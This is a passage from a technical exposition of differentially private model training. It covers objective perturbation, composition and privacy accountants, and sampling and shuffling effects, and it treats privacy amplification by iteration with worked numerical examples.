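For a fixed g, this would be the usual expression for adding Gaussian noise to a gradient. But g depends on y and hence on z, so it could point in the same direction as z, whose length is about σ√d. A generalised linear model limits this alignment because each record's gradient is a multiple of its features, so g lies in the plane spanned by the features of the two differing records. Only the two components of z in that plane matter, however many weights the model has.

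At the exact minimiser, J = −H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at y, so the Jacobian ratio equals det H/det H′. H and H′ share the terms from the penalty and the n − 1 common records, and each has one extra term from its own differing record. If K is the largest curvature of a single record's loss, this extra term raises the log determinant by between 0 and ln(1 + K/(nm)). The logarithm of the ratio is therefore at most ln(1 + K/(nm)), half the classical bound. In the running example, K = M − m = 0.9 and the bound is 0.009.

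### Why stopping after N steps is enough

After N steps the gradient of the tilted objective is not exactly zero, but each step multiplies it by a matrix that shrinks it to at most ρ = 1 − ηm times its length. (Watkins and Arora write μ for m.) The noise is therefore

z = −∇F(w_N) + ξ, with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ρ^N · ‖∇F(0) + z‖.

The correction to the Gaussian ratio vanishes at the same exponential rate.

The Jacobian takes more work. Differentiating the update with respect to z gives

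J_{k+1} = (I − ηH_k)J_k − ηI, J₀ = 0,

where H_k contains the second derivatives at w_k. These matrices change along the way, and their products need not be symmetric. Without further argument, two different noise vectors might lead to the same model, and the simple density formula would fail.

Watkins and Arora compare J_N with the Jacobian of a loss whose second derivatives stay fixed at their final value H. That Jacobian is −H⁻¹(I − (I − ηH)^N), which is always invertible. At step k the model is within a constant times ρ^k of its final position, so using H instead of H_k causes an error of order ρ^k. The remaining N − 1 − k steps shrink that error by a factor of ρ^(N−1−k). Each of the N steps contributes an error of order ρ^(N−1), so the total is of order Nρ^(N−1), which tends to zero.

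The comparison works only for noise vectors of bounded length, and δ has to cover the others. For a chosen u, the noise exceeds the allowed length with probability at most e^(−u²/2). The final guarantee holds for every ε ≥ ε₀ with

δ = e^(−u²/2) + (2G/σ) · Q( (ε − ε₀)σ/G ),

where Q(t) = φ(t) − tΦ(−t) and φ is the density of N(0, 1). As N grows, ε₀ falls towards G²/(2σ²) + ln(1 + K/(nm)), and u can grow slowly with N so that the first term of δ vanishes.

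For a generalised linear model with the running example's constants, G is 0.002 and σ is 0.02. The limit of ε₀ is 0.014, and ε is about 0.37 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single step of noisy gradient descent with the same σ has ε = 0.34.

### A logistic regression example

Watkins and Arora calculate the guarantee for logistic regression with n = 10⁶ records, d = 10⁴ weights, features of length at most 1 and m = 0.01. The smoothness constant is M = 0.26, the step size is 1/M, and the noise is σ = 10⁻⁵, five times G. With u = 6, their theorem requires at least 1,319 steps. After N = 1,500 steps, δ is 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1, so the model is (1, 10⁻⁷)-differentially private. A more precise version of the same analysis guarantees this privacy level after 519 steps.

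The noise reduces accuracy only slightly here. With probability 99% over the draw of the data, the expected regularised loss on new records is at most 0.059 above the best possible. Almost all of this 0.059 comes from the limited sample, and only 0.0001 comes from the noise. For comparison, a model with all weights at zero has a loss of 0.69.

The required number of steps increases quickly as the penalty weakens. For m = 0.001 the theorem requires 16,148 steps instead of 1,319. At least part of this requirement comes from the method of proof, because for linear losses with the same kind of penalty, the released model is a rescaled Gaussian whose privacy is the same after one step as after a thousand. In that case, Watkins and Arora's bound on the Gaussian ratio gives δ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1 and σ = 5G, about twice the exact value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸.

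### Comparing the two methods

| | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation (Watkins and Arora) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Smooth and convex; strong convexity stops the gap from growing | Generalised linear model with a quadratic penalty and slowly changing curvature |
| Batches | Full or small | Full |
| Projection onto a convex set | Allowed | Not covered |
| Number of steps | Any number fixed in advance | At least a threshold computed from public constants |

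Neither method requires the exact minimiser, but both must keep the intermediate models secret. Output perturbation adds no noise to them. In objective perturbation, anyone who sees two successive models can compute ∇F(w_k) + z, and subtracting one such value from another removes z. Privacy also depends on the starting point. Watkins and Arora give an example in which training starts at a multiple of z, the noise cancels, and the algorithm releases an unprotected model.

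For a quadratic loss with the constants of the running example, output perturbation with noise of 0.2 per weight and objective perturbation with σ = 0.02 give nearly the same privacy (ε = 0.34 and 0.37 at δ = 10⁻⁵) but differ in accuracy. Objective perturbation moves the minimum by −H⁻¹z, which has standard deviation σ/h in a direction of curvature h. In the flattest direction this standard deviation is 0.2, the same as for output perturbation, and both methods raise the expected loss by 0.002. In the steepest direction it is 0.02, so objective perturbation raises the expected loss by 0.0002, while output perturbation raises it by 0.02, a hundred times as much.

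The difference between output and objective perturbation depends on how many directions are steep. In a generalised linear model with bounded features, the data contribute a total curvature of at most K = 0.9 across all directions. With two weights, one steep and one flat, the total increase in loss is 0.022 for output perturbation and 0.0022 for objective perturbation. With 100 weights, most directions must be nearly flat, and the totals are at most 0.22 and 0.20 respectively.

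## Adding up the cost of every step

Output perturbation and objective perturbation protect only the finished model. Noisy gradient descent adds fresh noise at every step, so a developer could also publish the intermediate models. The standard analysis, *composition*, bounds the privacy loss from each step and combines these bounds as if the developer published every intermediate model.

### From one step to many

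The simplest rule adds up the ε's and the δ's. In the running example, one step is (0.45, 10⁻⁷)-differentially private, so 100 steps are (45, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private. This bound is valid but far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the noise helps the attacker as much as possible at every step, when at some steps it misleads the attacker.

A better rule follows from the Gaussian noise. Suppose the attacker sees all the models w₁, …, w_T and has to decide between two neighbouring datasets. Each step is 0.1-Gaussian private whatever model it starts from, so it provides no more evidence than a single draw from either N(0, 1) or N(0.1, 1), and T steps provide no more than T independent draws. Together the draws form a Gaussian vector centred either on the origin or on the point (0.1, …, 0.1), which is 0.1√T away. The whole run is therefore μ-Gaussian private with

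μ = 0.1√T.

In general, the squares of the parameters add up, so μ² = μ₁² + … + μ_T². Dong and colleagues proved a composition theorem that covers steps whose starting point depends on earlier noise, as it does here.

For Rényi differential privacy, the costs of the steps add. The ratio of the probabilities of a whole sequence of models under the two datasets is the product of the ratios for the single steps. Averaging over the last step, with all earlier models held fixed, contributes a factor of at most e^((α−1)ρ_T) to the expectation in the Rényi divergence, where ρ_T is the cost of that step. The same argument applies to each earlier step in turn. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α−1 gives a total of at most ρ₁ + … + ρ_T, which is 0.005αT in the running example.

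| Steps | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, exact formula | ε from the Rényi bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 91.8 | 98.0 |

At μ = 10, an attacker could push both error rates down to about three in ten million, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. To keep μ at 0.5 for 10,000 steps, the developer would have to raise σ from 0.02 to 0.4.

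### What composition assumes and what it covers

Composition only requires a limit on how much one record can change a step, so the loss need not be convex or even smooth. For neural networks, developers enforce this limit by *clipping*, which scales any record's gradient that is longer than a chosen C down to length C. C then takes the place of L. Noisy gradient descent with clipping and small random batches is called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent).

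In return, the guarantee holds even if every intermediate model is published. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for private training, says that theoretical guarantees often assume an attacker with unreasonable powers, including access to every saved model.

If the developer does publish everything, the bound cannot be improved in general. In the earlier example with linear losses, the differing record has opposite gradients in the two datasets, so every step shifts by exactly 0.1 standard deviations. An attacker who combines the steps achieves exactly μ = 0.1√T.

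The bound is also tight for the last model when the losses are linear and there is no projection, but not for every loss. In the linear case, the last model contains the sum of all the noisy gradients. The differing record shifts this sum T times as far as in one step, while the noise grows only by a factor of √T, so μ is again 0.1√T.

Now give record i the loss ½‖w − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ has length at most 1, and use a step size of 1. A step from any model w leads to

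w − (w − x̄ + Z) = x̄ − Z,

where x̄ is the average of the records. Each step forgets the previous model and outputs the average with fresh noise. Replacing a record moves x̄ by at most 0.002, a tenth of the noise. An attacker who sees 10,000 models can average them, which reduces the noise by a factor of 100, so μ is 10. An attacker who sees only the last model has a single noisy copy, and μ is 0.1. Composition gives 10 in both cases.

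For earlier analyses, Altschuler and Talwar quote a rate of αL²T/(n²σ²) up to a constant, which also grows linearly with T. The linear example shows that any better bound for the last model must use some property of the losses or the domain.

### Random batches

Most training uses small batches. If a step draws its batch at random and nobody learns which records were drawn, the differing record is usually not in the batch, and this improves privacy. Researchers call this *amplification by sampling*.

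Suppose a step draws a random batch of b of the n records and is (ε, δ)-differentially private for someone who knows the batch. Let p = b/n be the probability that the batch contains the record on which S and S′ differ. Let R be the distribution of the step's output when the batch does not contain that record, and let P and Q be the distributions under S and S′ when it does. The output then has distribution (1 − p)R + pP under S and (1 − p)R + pQ under S′.

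Replacing one record in a batch turns P into Q. It also turns P into R, if another record takes the differing record's place. For every event, P is therefore at most e^ε·Q + δ and also at most e^ε·R + δ. A suitable weighted average of these two inequalities shows that the step is (ε′, pδ)-differentially private with

ε′ = ln( 1 + p(e^ε − 1) ).

With ε = 1 and batches of 1% of the data, ε′ is 0.017.

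But the differing record also has more weight in a small batch. What matters is the *noise multiplier* ν = bσ/L, the noise on the sum of the batch's gradients divided by the largest length of a single gradient. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, derived the Rényi cost of one step for small p. To leading order it is

α( e^(4/ν²) − e^(2/ν²) )p².

When ν is large, this is about 2αp²/ν². Substituting p = b/n and ν = bσ/L gives 2αL²/(n²σ²), the same privacy loss as a full-batch step. The batch size cancels because a smaller batch uses the differing record less often but gives it more weight, and with enough noise these effects offset each other. When ν is small, the exponential terms dominate. In the running example, batches of 10 records have ν = 0.2. Whenever a batch includes the differing record, the two possible results are ten standard deviations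 apart, so an attacker can easily tell them apart.

### The moments accountant

The first method to make this kind of accounting practical for neural networks was the *moments accountant*, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It tracks the *privacy loss*, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under one dataset than under the other. For an output x this is ln(P(x)/Q(x)). For each λ > 0, the accountant bounds

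ln E[ e^(λ · privacy loss) ],

with x drawn from P, and adds these bounds over the steps. The quantity equals λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1, so Rényi differential privacy now includes the moments accountant as a special case. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) defines each bound as a maximum over neighbouring datasets and over any extra input the step receives, such as earlier models. This is why the bounds add even when later steps depend on earlier ones.

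Composition theorems before 2016 usually combined only the pair (ε, δ) for each step. The *strong composition theorem* of 2010 gives a total ε that grows roughly like √T when each step's ε is small, but it uses no information about the noise beyond these pairs. Abadi and colleagues applied this theorem and their own method, the moments accountant, to the same training, so any difference in ε came from the mathematics alone. They used batches of 1% of the data, ν = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After 100 passes through the data, or 10,000 steps, strong composition gave ε = 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55.

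### Accounting without loss

Even exact Rényi bounds leave out some information. Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021) demonstrate this in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* with *randomised response*, in which a person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability, here 73%, and otherwise lies. This method satisfies the Rényi bound α/2 at every order α, which is exactly the divergence of a Gaussian step with μ = 1. At δ = 0.3, the Gaussian step has ε = 0.277, but randomised response has ε = 0.471. Anyone who knows only the Rényi bounds cannot tell the two apart and must report an ε of at least 0.471 for both.

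*Lossless accountants* avoid this by keeping the entire distribution of the privacy loss. The losses of independent steps add, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the steps' distributions, which can be calculated quickly with Fourier transforms. For a Gaussian step, the privacy loss has distribution N(μ²/2, μ²), so the total after T steps has distribution N(Tμ²/2, Tμ²), which is again that of a single Gaussian step with parameter √T·μ. If L_T is the total privacy loss, δ(ε) is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L_T)). Accountants that use the error curves of f-differential privacy keep the same information in another form.

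However, the privacy loss depends on the pair of datasets, and there may be no single worst pair. One pair can be the worst for small ε and another for large ε. Zhu and colleagues solved this problem with a *dominating pair*, two distributions that need not come from any actual datasets. To define it, they use the *hockey-stick divergence*

H_γ(P‖Q) = E_{x∼Q}[ max(0, P(x)/Q(x) − γ) ].

An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when this divergence, at γ = e^ε, is at most δ for all neighbouring datasets. A pair (P, Q) dominates an algorithm A if

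H_γ(A(S)‖A(S′)) ≤ H_γ(P‖Q) for all neighbouring S, S′ and all γ ≥ 0.

Zhu and colleagues proved that every algorithm has a tightest dominating pair, meaning that no smaller bound holds at any γ. They also proved that if (P, Q) dominates one step and (P′, Q′) dominates the next, then (P × P′, Q × Q′) dominates the two steps together. An accountant can therefore find a pair for each step and multiply the pairs together.

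Suppose each record joins the batch independently with probability p (*Poisson sampling*) and neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. Sampling then changes the pair (P, Q) to ((1 − p)Q + pP, Q) for a removed record and to (P, (1 − p)P + pQ) for an added one. The accountant composes each version separately and returns the larger δ. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier work on such accountants used only the first version and so proved privacy only for removal.

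After many steps the total privacy loss is close to a normal distribution, by a central limit theorem. Bu, Dong, Long and Su used this in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) to approximate a whole training run by a single μ. For Poisson sampling, *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) gives the formula

μ ≈ p√( T(e^(1/ν²) − 1) ).

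With Abadi and colleagues' settings and 10,000 steps, μ is 0.25 and ε is about 0.94, compared with 1.26 from the moments accountant. But the formula is an approximation and can understate the privacy loss, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to compute the distribution itself and bound the numerical error.

### When a Rényi accountant gives the better bound

If a Rényi accountant and a lossless accountant start from the same dominating pair, the lossless one's ε is never larger. In October 2026, Bok showed that they need not start from the same pair for DP-SGD with fixed-size batches and neighbouring datasets that differ by replacement.

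For a single step, we measure distances in units of the noise and place the origin at the output's centre when another record takes the differing record's place in the batch. Let a be the centre when the batch contains the differing record from S, and b the centre when it contains the one from S′. Any two of these three points are at most Δ = 2/ν apart. The output under S is a mixture, centred at a with probability p and at the origin otherwise. We compare it with the output under S′, which is the same mixture with b in place of a.

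A hockey-stick dominating pair must bound the hockey-stick divergence for every γ. The worst case for γ ≥ 1 puts a at distance Δ and b at the origin, and the positions are swapped for γ < 1. The lossless accountant must combine these into a single pair that is worse than either configuration, and the excess builds up over many steps.

A Rényi bound of order α has to satisfy only one inequality, so a single configuration is enough. Bok proved that in the worst case the origin, a and b form an isosceles triangle, with a at distance Δ from both of the others. For small p the triangle is equilateral. It may still be possible to improve on this, since three gradients of length at most C cannot all be 2C apart.

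The table compares ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ for ν = 2 and batches of 1% of the data. The last column shows the ε from the better of two earlier Rényi accountants.

| Steps | Bok's Rényi accountant | Lossless accountants | Earlier Rényi accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 4.02 |
| 4,000 | 4.75 | 5.28 | 8.14 |
| 16,000 | 10.48 | 11.83 | 15.83 |

In short runs, the loss from converting Rényi bounds to ε outweighs the gain from the better worst case. With ν = 1, the lossless accountants gave a smaller ε in every comparison at this δ. In longer runs with more noise, Bok's accountant usually gave the smaller ε, by up to about 13%. This advantage shrinks when the noise is large, because the two worst cases are then almost equally bad. At ν = 8, the two methods' values of ε differ by at most 4% for batches containing 4% of the data.

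Both bounds are valid, so a developer can compute both and report the smaller one. Nobody yet knows whether a lossless accountant could avoid combining the two worst cases.

### Shuffled batches

Most training code shuffles the data once per pass instead of drawing each batch independently, as Poisson sampling does, because random access to large datasets is slow. Many developers still report the ε for Poisson sampling. McKenna and colleagues warn that shuffling invalidates that guarantee, even though it hardly affects accuracy.

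Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied how much noise a single shuffled pass needs. One dataset contains the differing record, and the other has a blank with zero gradient in its place. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows every other gradient, so they can subtract the known gradients, which leaves one number for each of the M steps. If the record is missing, all M numbers are draws from N(0, 1). If it is present and has the largest permitted gradient, one of them, at an unknown position, is drawn from N(1/ν, 1) instead.

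The attacker can look at the largest number. Among M draws of pure noise, the largest is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). Suppose 1/ν is at least this large, and the attacker decides the record is present if any number exceeds 1/ν. The shifted number exceeds 1/ν half the time, so the attacker misses the record at most half the time. The false-alarm rate is at most 1/√(4π ln M), or 11% for a pass of 1,000 steps. The two error rates add up to less than 0.6, compared with 1 for guessing.

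To rule out this attack, the noise multiplier has to be above

1/√(2 ln M),

which is 0.27 for 1,000 steps and 0.17 for 23 million. The same threshold applies to Poisson sampling with a somewhat weaker conclusion, because the record then has about a 37% chance of never being drawn during the pass.

Noise at the threshold is far from sufficient. For the image dataset CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29, at which an accountant for shuffled batches gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Accuracy after 25 passes fell from 82% without noise to 43% with it. With batches of 512 and a threshold of 0.33, the drop was smaller, from 80% to 62%. Ertan and van Dijk had tuned most training settings for noiseless training, so these drops are larger than the noise alone requires.

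The result rules out good privacy only at very low noise, whereas Abadi and colleagues' example used a noise multiplier of 4. It also assumes the attacker sees every update. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this assumption rather than to the algorithm.

Newer sampling schemes assign each record to a random step. This is nearly as convenient as shuffling, and the privacy accounting can be close to that for Poisson sampling. The threshold also applies to these schemes if each record is used once per pass.

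### What the software libraries compute

The main libraries now offer both lossless and Rényi accountants. Opacus, a library for PyTorch, uses a lossless accountant by default and offers Rényi accounting and the central-limit approximation as alternatives, according to its documentation, *Privacy Engine*. JAX-Privacy builds on Google's accounting library. Google's *Privacy Accountant* (2026) describes that library's lossless accountant as generally tight but sometimes slow, and its Rényi accountant as faster but not tight in general. By default, Google's library treats datasets as neighbouring if they differ by one added or removed record, so its figures are not directly comparable with figures for replacing a record.

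Opacus uses Poisson sampling by default. According to its documentation, the accounting assumptions no longer hold if the user turns this off, but the result can still be a good approximation. JAX-Privacy provides several sampling methods for the user to choose from.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found another mismatch between the privacy accounting and the code. The usual analysis covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but many programs divide that sum by the batch size or its expected value. If neighbouring datasets differ by an added record, the expected batch size differs too, and so does the noise in the result. With full batches and 1,000 records, one more record lowers the noise by 0.1%. An attacker who knows the gradients can measure the noise in every coordinate, and with a million weights this change in noise alone gives μ ≈ 1.4 per step.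 In Wang and colleagues' audits on small datasets, four published training methods leaked more than the usual guarantee allows. Three of the four use Opacus.

Dividing by a fixed public number avoids the problem because it is post-processing. Under replacement with fixed-size batches, n and b are the same for both datasets, so dividing by b is safe.

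## How later noisy steps hide an earlier record

Composition assumes that an attacker sees the model after every step. If the developer instead publishes only the last model, and training uses each record once, then every step after the one that uses a record adds noise independent of that record. Does this later noise make the record harder to detect?

It does if the later steps add noise and otherwise leave the model alone. Suppose that replacing the record moves the model by s, and that each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. After k noisy steps, counting the record's own, the total noise has standard deviation τ√k. The last model is then μ-Gaussian private with

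μ = s/(τ√k).

After 100 steps, μ is a tenth of what it was after one.

Real training steps also apply a gradient map, so this calculation no longer works. Post-processing guarantees only that μ stays at or below s/τ. In 2018, Feldman and colleagues proved that the privacy gain from later noise holds for any sequence of nonexpansive maps. They called this effect *privacy amplification by iteration*.

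### A divergence that allows for a shift

Right after the noiseless part of the differing step, we know only that the two models are at most s apart. We want to bound a Rényi divergence at the end of training, but a small distance does not imply a small divergence. Two fixed models that are 0.01 apart have infinite Rényi divergence, because an attacker who sees one of them can tell for certain which it is. The proof therefore uses a measure that combines distance and divergence.

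The *∞-Wasserstein distance* W∞(P, P′) between two distributions is the smallest z for which we can turn P into P′ by moving every point by at most z. It is 3 for N(0, 1) and N(3, 1), since moving every point by 3 turns one into the other. It is infinite for N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), because points in the tails would have to move arbitrarily far.

The *shifted Rényi divergence* is the smallest Rényi divergence from Q that we can reach after moving the points of P by at most z:

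D_α^(z)(P‖Q) = inf { D_α(P′‖Q) : W∞(P, P′) ≤ z }.

With z = 0 this is the ordinary Rényi divergence, and a larger z never makes it larger. It is zero for two fixed models at distance z, because we can move one onto the other.

### How maps and noise change the shifted divergence

A training step applies a gradient map and then adds noise. Feldman and colleagues proved one lemma for each part.

*Maps.* Let φ and φ′ be nonexpansive maps that send any given point to places at most s apart. Then for any random models X and X′,

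D_α^(z+s)( φ(X)‖φ′(X′) ) ≤ D_α^(z)( X‖X′ ).

To prove this, let Y be the moved version of X that attains the shifted divergence on the right, so Y is always within z of X. Applying φ′ to both Y and X′ is post-processing, which cannot increase their divergence. It remains to check that φ′(Y) is within z + s of φ(X):

‖φ(X) − φ′(Y)‖ ≤ ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)‖ + ‖φ(Y) − φ′(Y)‖ ≤ z + s.

The first term is at most z because φ is nonexpansive. No other step of the proof requires this property. If both runs use the same map, s is zero and the allowed shift stays at z.

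*Noise.* Let Z and Z′ be independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ in each coordinate. For any a ≥ 0,

D_α^(z)( X + Z‖X′ + Z′ ) ≤ D_α^(z+a)( X‖X′ ) + αa²/(2τ²).

Noise therefore lets us reduce the allowed shift by a, but the bound on the divergence grows by the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians whose centres are a apart.

Take z = 0 first. Let X + W be the moved version of X that attains the shifted divergence on the right, with W never longer than a. We can write X + Z as the sum of X + W and Z − W. Adding two numbers is post-processing, so the divergence between the sums is at most the divergence between the pairs

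(X + W, Z − W) and (X′, Z′).

As in the proof of composition, the divergence between the pairs is at most the divergence between their first entries plus the largest divergence between their second entries given the first. The first entries contribute D_α^(a)(X‖X′). For any given W, Z − W is a Gaussian centred at −W, at most a from the centre of Z′, so the second entries contribute at most αa²/(2τ²). If X + W does not determine W, then Z − W given X + W is a mixture of such Gaussians, which is no further from Z′ than the furthest of them.

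For z > 0, W can be up to z + a long. We split it into a piece of length at most z and a remainder of length at most a. The shift allowed on the left side covers the first piece, and the argument for z = 0 handles the remainder.

### The amplification theorem

Now let two runs start from the same model, with maps φ₁, …, φ_T on one dataset and φ′₁, …, φ′_T on its neighbour. Let s_t be the step gap at step t and τ the noise on the model. Choose any amounts a₁, …, a_T ≥ 0 and keep track of the remaining shift

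z_t = (s₁ + … + s_t) − (a₁ + … + a_t).

If z_t is never negative and z_T = 0, then

D_α(w_T‖w′_T) ≤ α(a₁² + … + a_T²)/(2τ²).

The proof applies the two lemmas at every step. The models are identical before training, so the shift starts at zero. At step t, the map increases the shift by s_t, and the noise reduces it by a_t, which adds αa_t²/(2τ²) to the divergence bound. The shift cannot become negative because noise can only hide a difference that already exists. No shift remains at the end, so the bound holds for the ordinary Rényi divergence.

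The argument also covers projections. We treat each projection as the first part of the next map, which stays nonexpansive, and the last projection as post-processing. Altschuler and Talwar extended the lemma to random maps, so it also covers random batches if the two runs can share their random choices.

The choice of a₁, …, a_T affects the proof but not the training, so we can pick the values that give the smallest bound.

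### Spreading the shift evenly

Suppose the datasets differ in a record that training uses only at step t. Then s_t = s and all other step gaps are zero. The amounts from step t onwards have to add up to s, and there are k = T − t + 1 such steps. If we take the whole shift at once, with a_t = s, the cost is αs²/(2τ²), the same as for a single published step. Since the cost depends on the squares, many small amounts are cheaper than one large amount. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

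s² = (a_t + … + a_T)² ≤ k(a_t² + … + a_T²),

with equality when every amount is s/k. The best bound is therefore

D_α(w_T‖w′_T) ≤ αs²/(2kτ²).

No better bound is possible for nonexpansive maps in general. If all later maps are the identity, the final models are Gaussians with centres s apart and standard deviation τ√k, and their divergence is exactly αs²/(2kτ²). The divergence is the same when later records have linear losses, because they move both runs by the same amount. Strictly contractive maps would also shrink the difference between the runs.

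Equal amounts are best only if all steps add the same noise. If step i adds noise τ_i, the best amounts are proportional to τ_i², and the sum of the τ_i² from step t onwards replaces kτ² in the bound. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) derives this version, which also covers step sizes that change during training.

### From Rényi bounds to Gaussian privacy

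The bound equals αμ²/2 with μ = s/(τ√k), the same as for a Gaussian with that μ. As the randomised response example showed, such a Rényi bound does not prove that the algorithm is μ-Gaussian private. Bok and colleagues proved μ-Gaussian privacy in 2024 by constructing the moved distribution explicitly.

The proof uses a third run that is identical to the run on S′ until just before step t. From then on, it uses the same noise as the run on S and moves a little closer to that run at each step, until the two coincide at step T. Each step i of the third run differs from a step on S′ only by a shift of length at most a_i, to which fresh noise is added. Telling these two steps apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(a_i/τ, 1) with a single draw. The squares of the parameters a_i/τ add up as in composition, which gives μ² = (a_t² + … + a_T²)/τ². Since the third run ends at the same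 point as the run on S, this bound applies to the final outputs on S and S′.

In *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* (2020), Asoodeh, Diaz and Calmon instead bounded how much each noisy step shrinks the hockey-stick divergence. In their numerical comparisons, this gave smaller privacy parameters than converting the 2018 Rényi bound.

### One pass through the data

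Feldman and colleagues applied the theorem to a single pass with one record per step. Each record's loss must be convex and M-smooth, with gradients no longer than L, and the step size must be at most 2/M. The step gap is 2ηL and the noise on the model is ησ. The record used at step t therefore has the Rényi bound

2αL² / ( σ²(n + 1 − t) ),

which corresponds to μ = 2L/(σ√(n + 1 − t)). The step size cancels again.

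A single record moves the model much further here than in a full-batch step, so the noise has to be larger. The guarantees below are for n = 1000, L = 1 and σ = 2.

| Record used at step | Noisy steps from then on | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 501 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 901 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 997 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.38 |

Composition gives μ = 1 for every record. Here, nine in ten records have a μ of 0.1 or less, and only the last three exceed 0.5. The order of the records can be public and need not be random. But differential privacy has to hold for every record, so the guarantee for the dataset is still μ = 1.

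The requirement that η ≤ 2/M rules out losses with kinks. Feldman and colleagues handle these by replacing the loss at w with its average over Gaussian perturbations of w with standard deviation λ. The result is convex and L/λ-smooth, and it differs from the original loss by at most Lλ√d. For η = 0.1 and L = 1, λ must be at least 0.05. With 100 weights, smoothing with λ = 0.05 could change the loss by up to 0.5, which is a lot. For generalised linear models, smoothing along a single dimension is enough, and the error does not grow with the number of weights.

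### When training uses a record more than once

With full batches, every step uses the differing record and so adds s to the shift. Over T steps, the amounts a_t must add up to sT, and setting a_t = s at every step gives the smallest bound, αTs²/(2τ²). This is the same as the bound from composition, and the earlier example with linear losses attains it. New differences arise as fast as the noise hides old ones. In the full-batch running example, μ is again 0.1√T.

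Cyclic batches lie between these two cases. Suppose training makes E passes in a fixed order with one record per step. The record used at step t of each pass is not needed again for n steps, so its shift of 2ηL can be spread over those n steps. Only the shift from the last pass has fewer steps left, n + 1 − t of them. Adding up the squares gives

μ² = (4L²/σ²) · ( (E − 1)/n + 1/(n + 1 − t) ).

With n = 1000, L = 1 and σ = 2, this gives the following values of μ.

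| Passes | First record | Last record | Composition, any record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 31.6 |

99 further passes barely matter for the last record, because later noise hides almost all of their effect. Feldman and colleagues showed that with n passes, the Rényi divergence is at most 4αL²/σ² for every record.

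The bound for the first record, 2αL²E/(nσ²), is also the privacy loss from nE steps that each use one secretly sampled record, when the noise is large. A fixed public order can therefore give early records about the same protection as secret random sampling. But the bound grows without limit as E increases. Altschuler and Talwar traced this growth to the original argument, which makes no use of a bounded domain.

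### Protecting the records used last

A record used in the final step has no later noise to hide it. Several changes to training address this problem.

With random stopping, the developer picks a random number T between 1 and n, takes T steps and publishes w_T. A record near the end of the data is probably never used, and if it is used, several noisy steps may follow it.

To bound the result, we would like to average the Rényi divergence over the stopping times, but for α > 1 the divergence of a mixture can exceed the average. Feldman and colleagues proved a weaker rule. If every divergence in the average is at most c/(α − 1) for some c ≤ 1, then the divergence of the mixture is at most 1 + c times the average. Applying this with c = 1 gives

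4αL²(1 + ln n)/(nσ²)

for every record. (Their paper has ln n instead of 1 + ln n, which is slightly too small.) The condition on the divergences requires σ ≥ L√(2α(α − 1)). With σ = 2 and L = 1, this allows orders only up to α = 2. At that order, the bound is 0.016, compared with 1 for the last record without random stopping.

Little of this gain carries over to ε. At order 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Mironov's conversion adds 11.5 to the Rényi bound. Feldman and colleagues say that the theorem does not improve the (ε, δ) guarantee for a single training run. A record's own step is the last one with probability 1/n, which is too large to be absorbed into δ = 10⁻⁵. A direct calculation gives a modest improvement. The δ of a mixture is at most the average of the δ values of its parts, so we can average the exact Gaussian formula over the stopping times. In the example, every record then has ε of about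 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, instead of 4.38 for the last record.

With random stopping, half of all runs use fewer than half of the records. The developer can instead use every record by shuffling them and keeping the order secret. Each record is then equally likely to be used at any step, so the same average applies and ε is again about 2.3. *Privacy Amplification via Iteration for Shuffled and Online PNSGD* (2021) studies shuffled passes and derives how quickly the added noise can shrink as the dataset grows while the privacy bound stays meaningful.

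With skipping, the developer picks a random number between 0 and n/2, skips that many records at the start and trains on the rest. The purpose is accuracy. Standard theory bounds the average loss of all the models in a run, which is the expected loss of a model picked at random. Stopping at a random point would satisfy this theory, but early records would no longer be guaranteed many later steps. Skipping also randomises the length of training, but each record that is used keeps all the steps after it. It does not improve privacy for the last record, which still has μ = 1.

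*Growing batches.* Feldman, Koren and Talwar increase the batch size towards the end of the pass, in a method they call Snowball-SGD. A record in a batch of size B moves the model by only 2ηL/B, so with k noisy steps from its own step onwards it has

μ = 2L/(Bσ√k).

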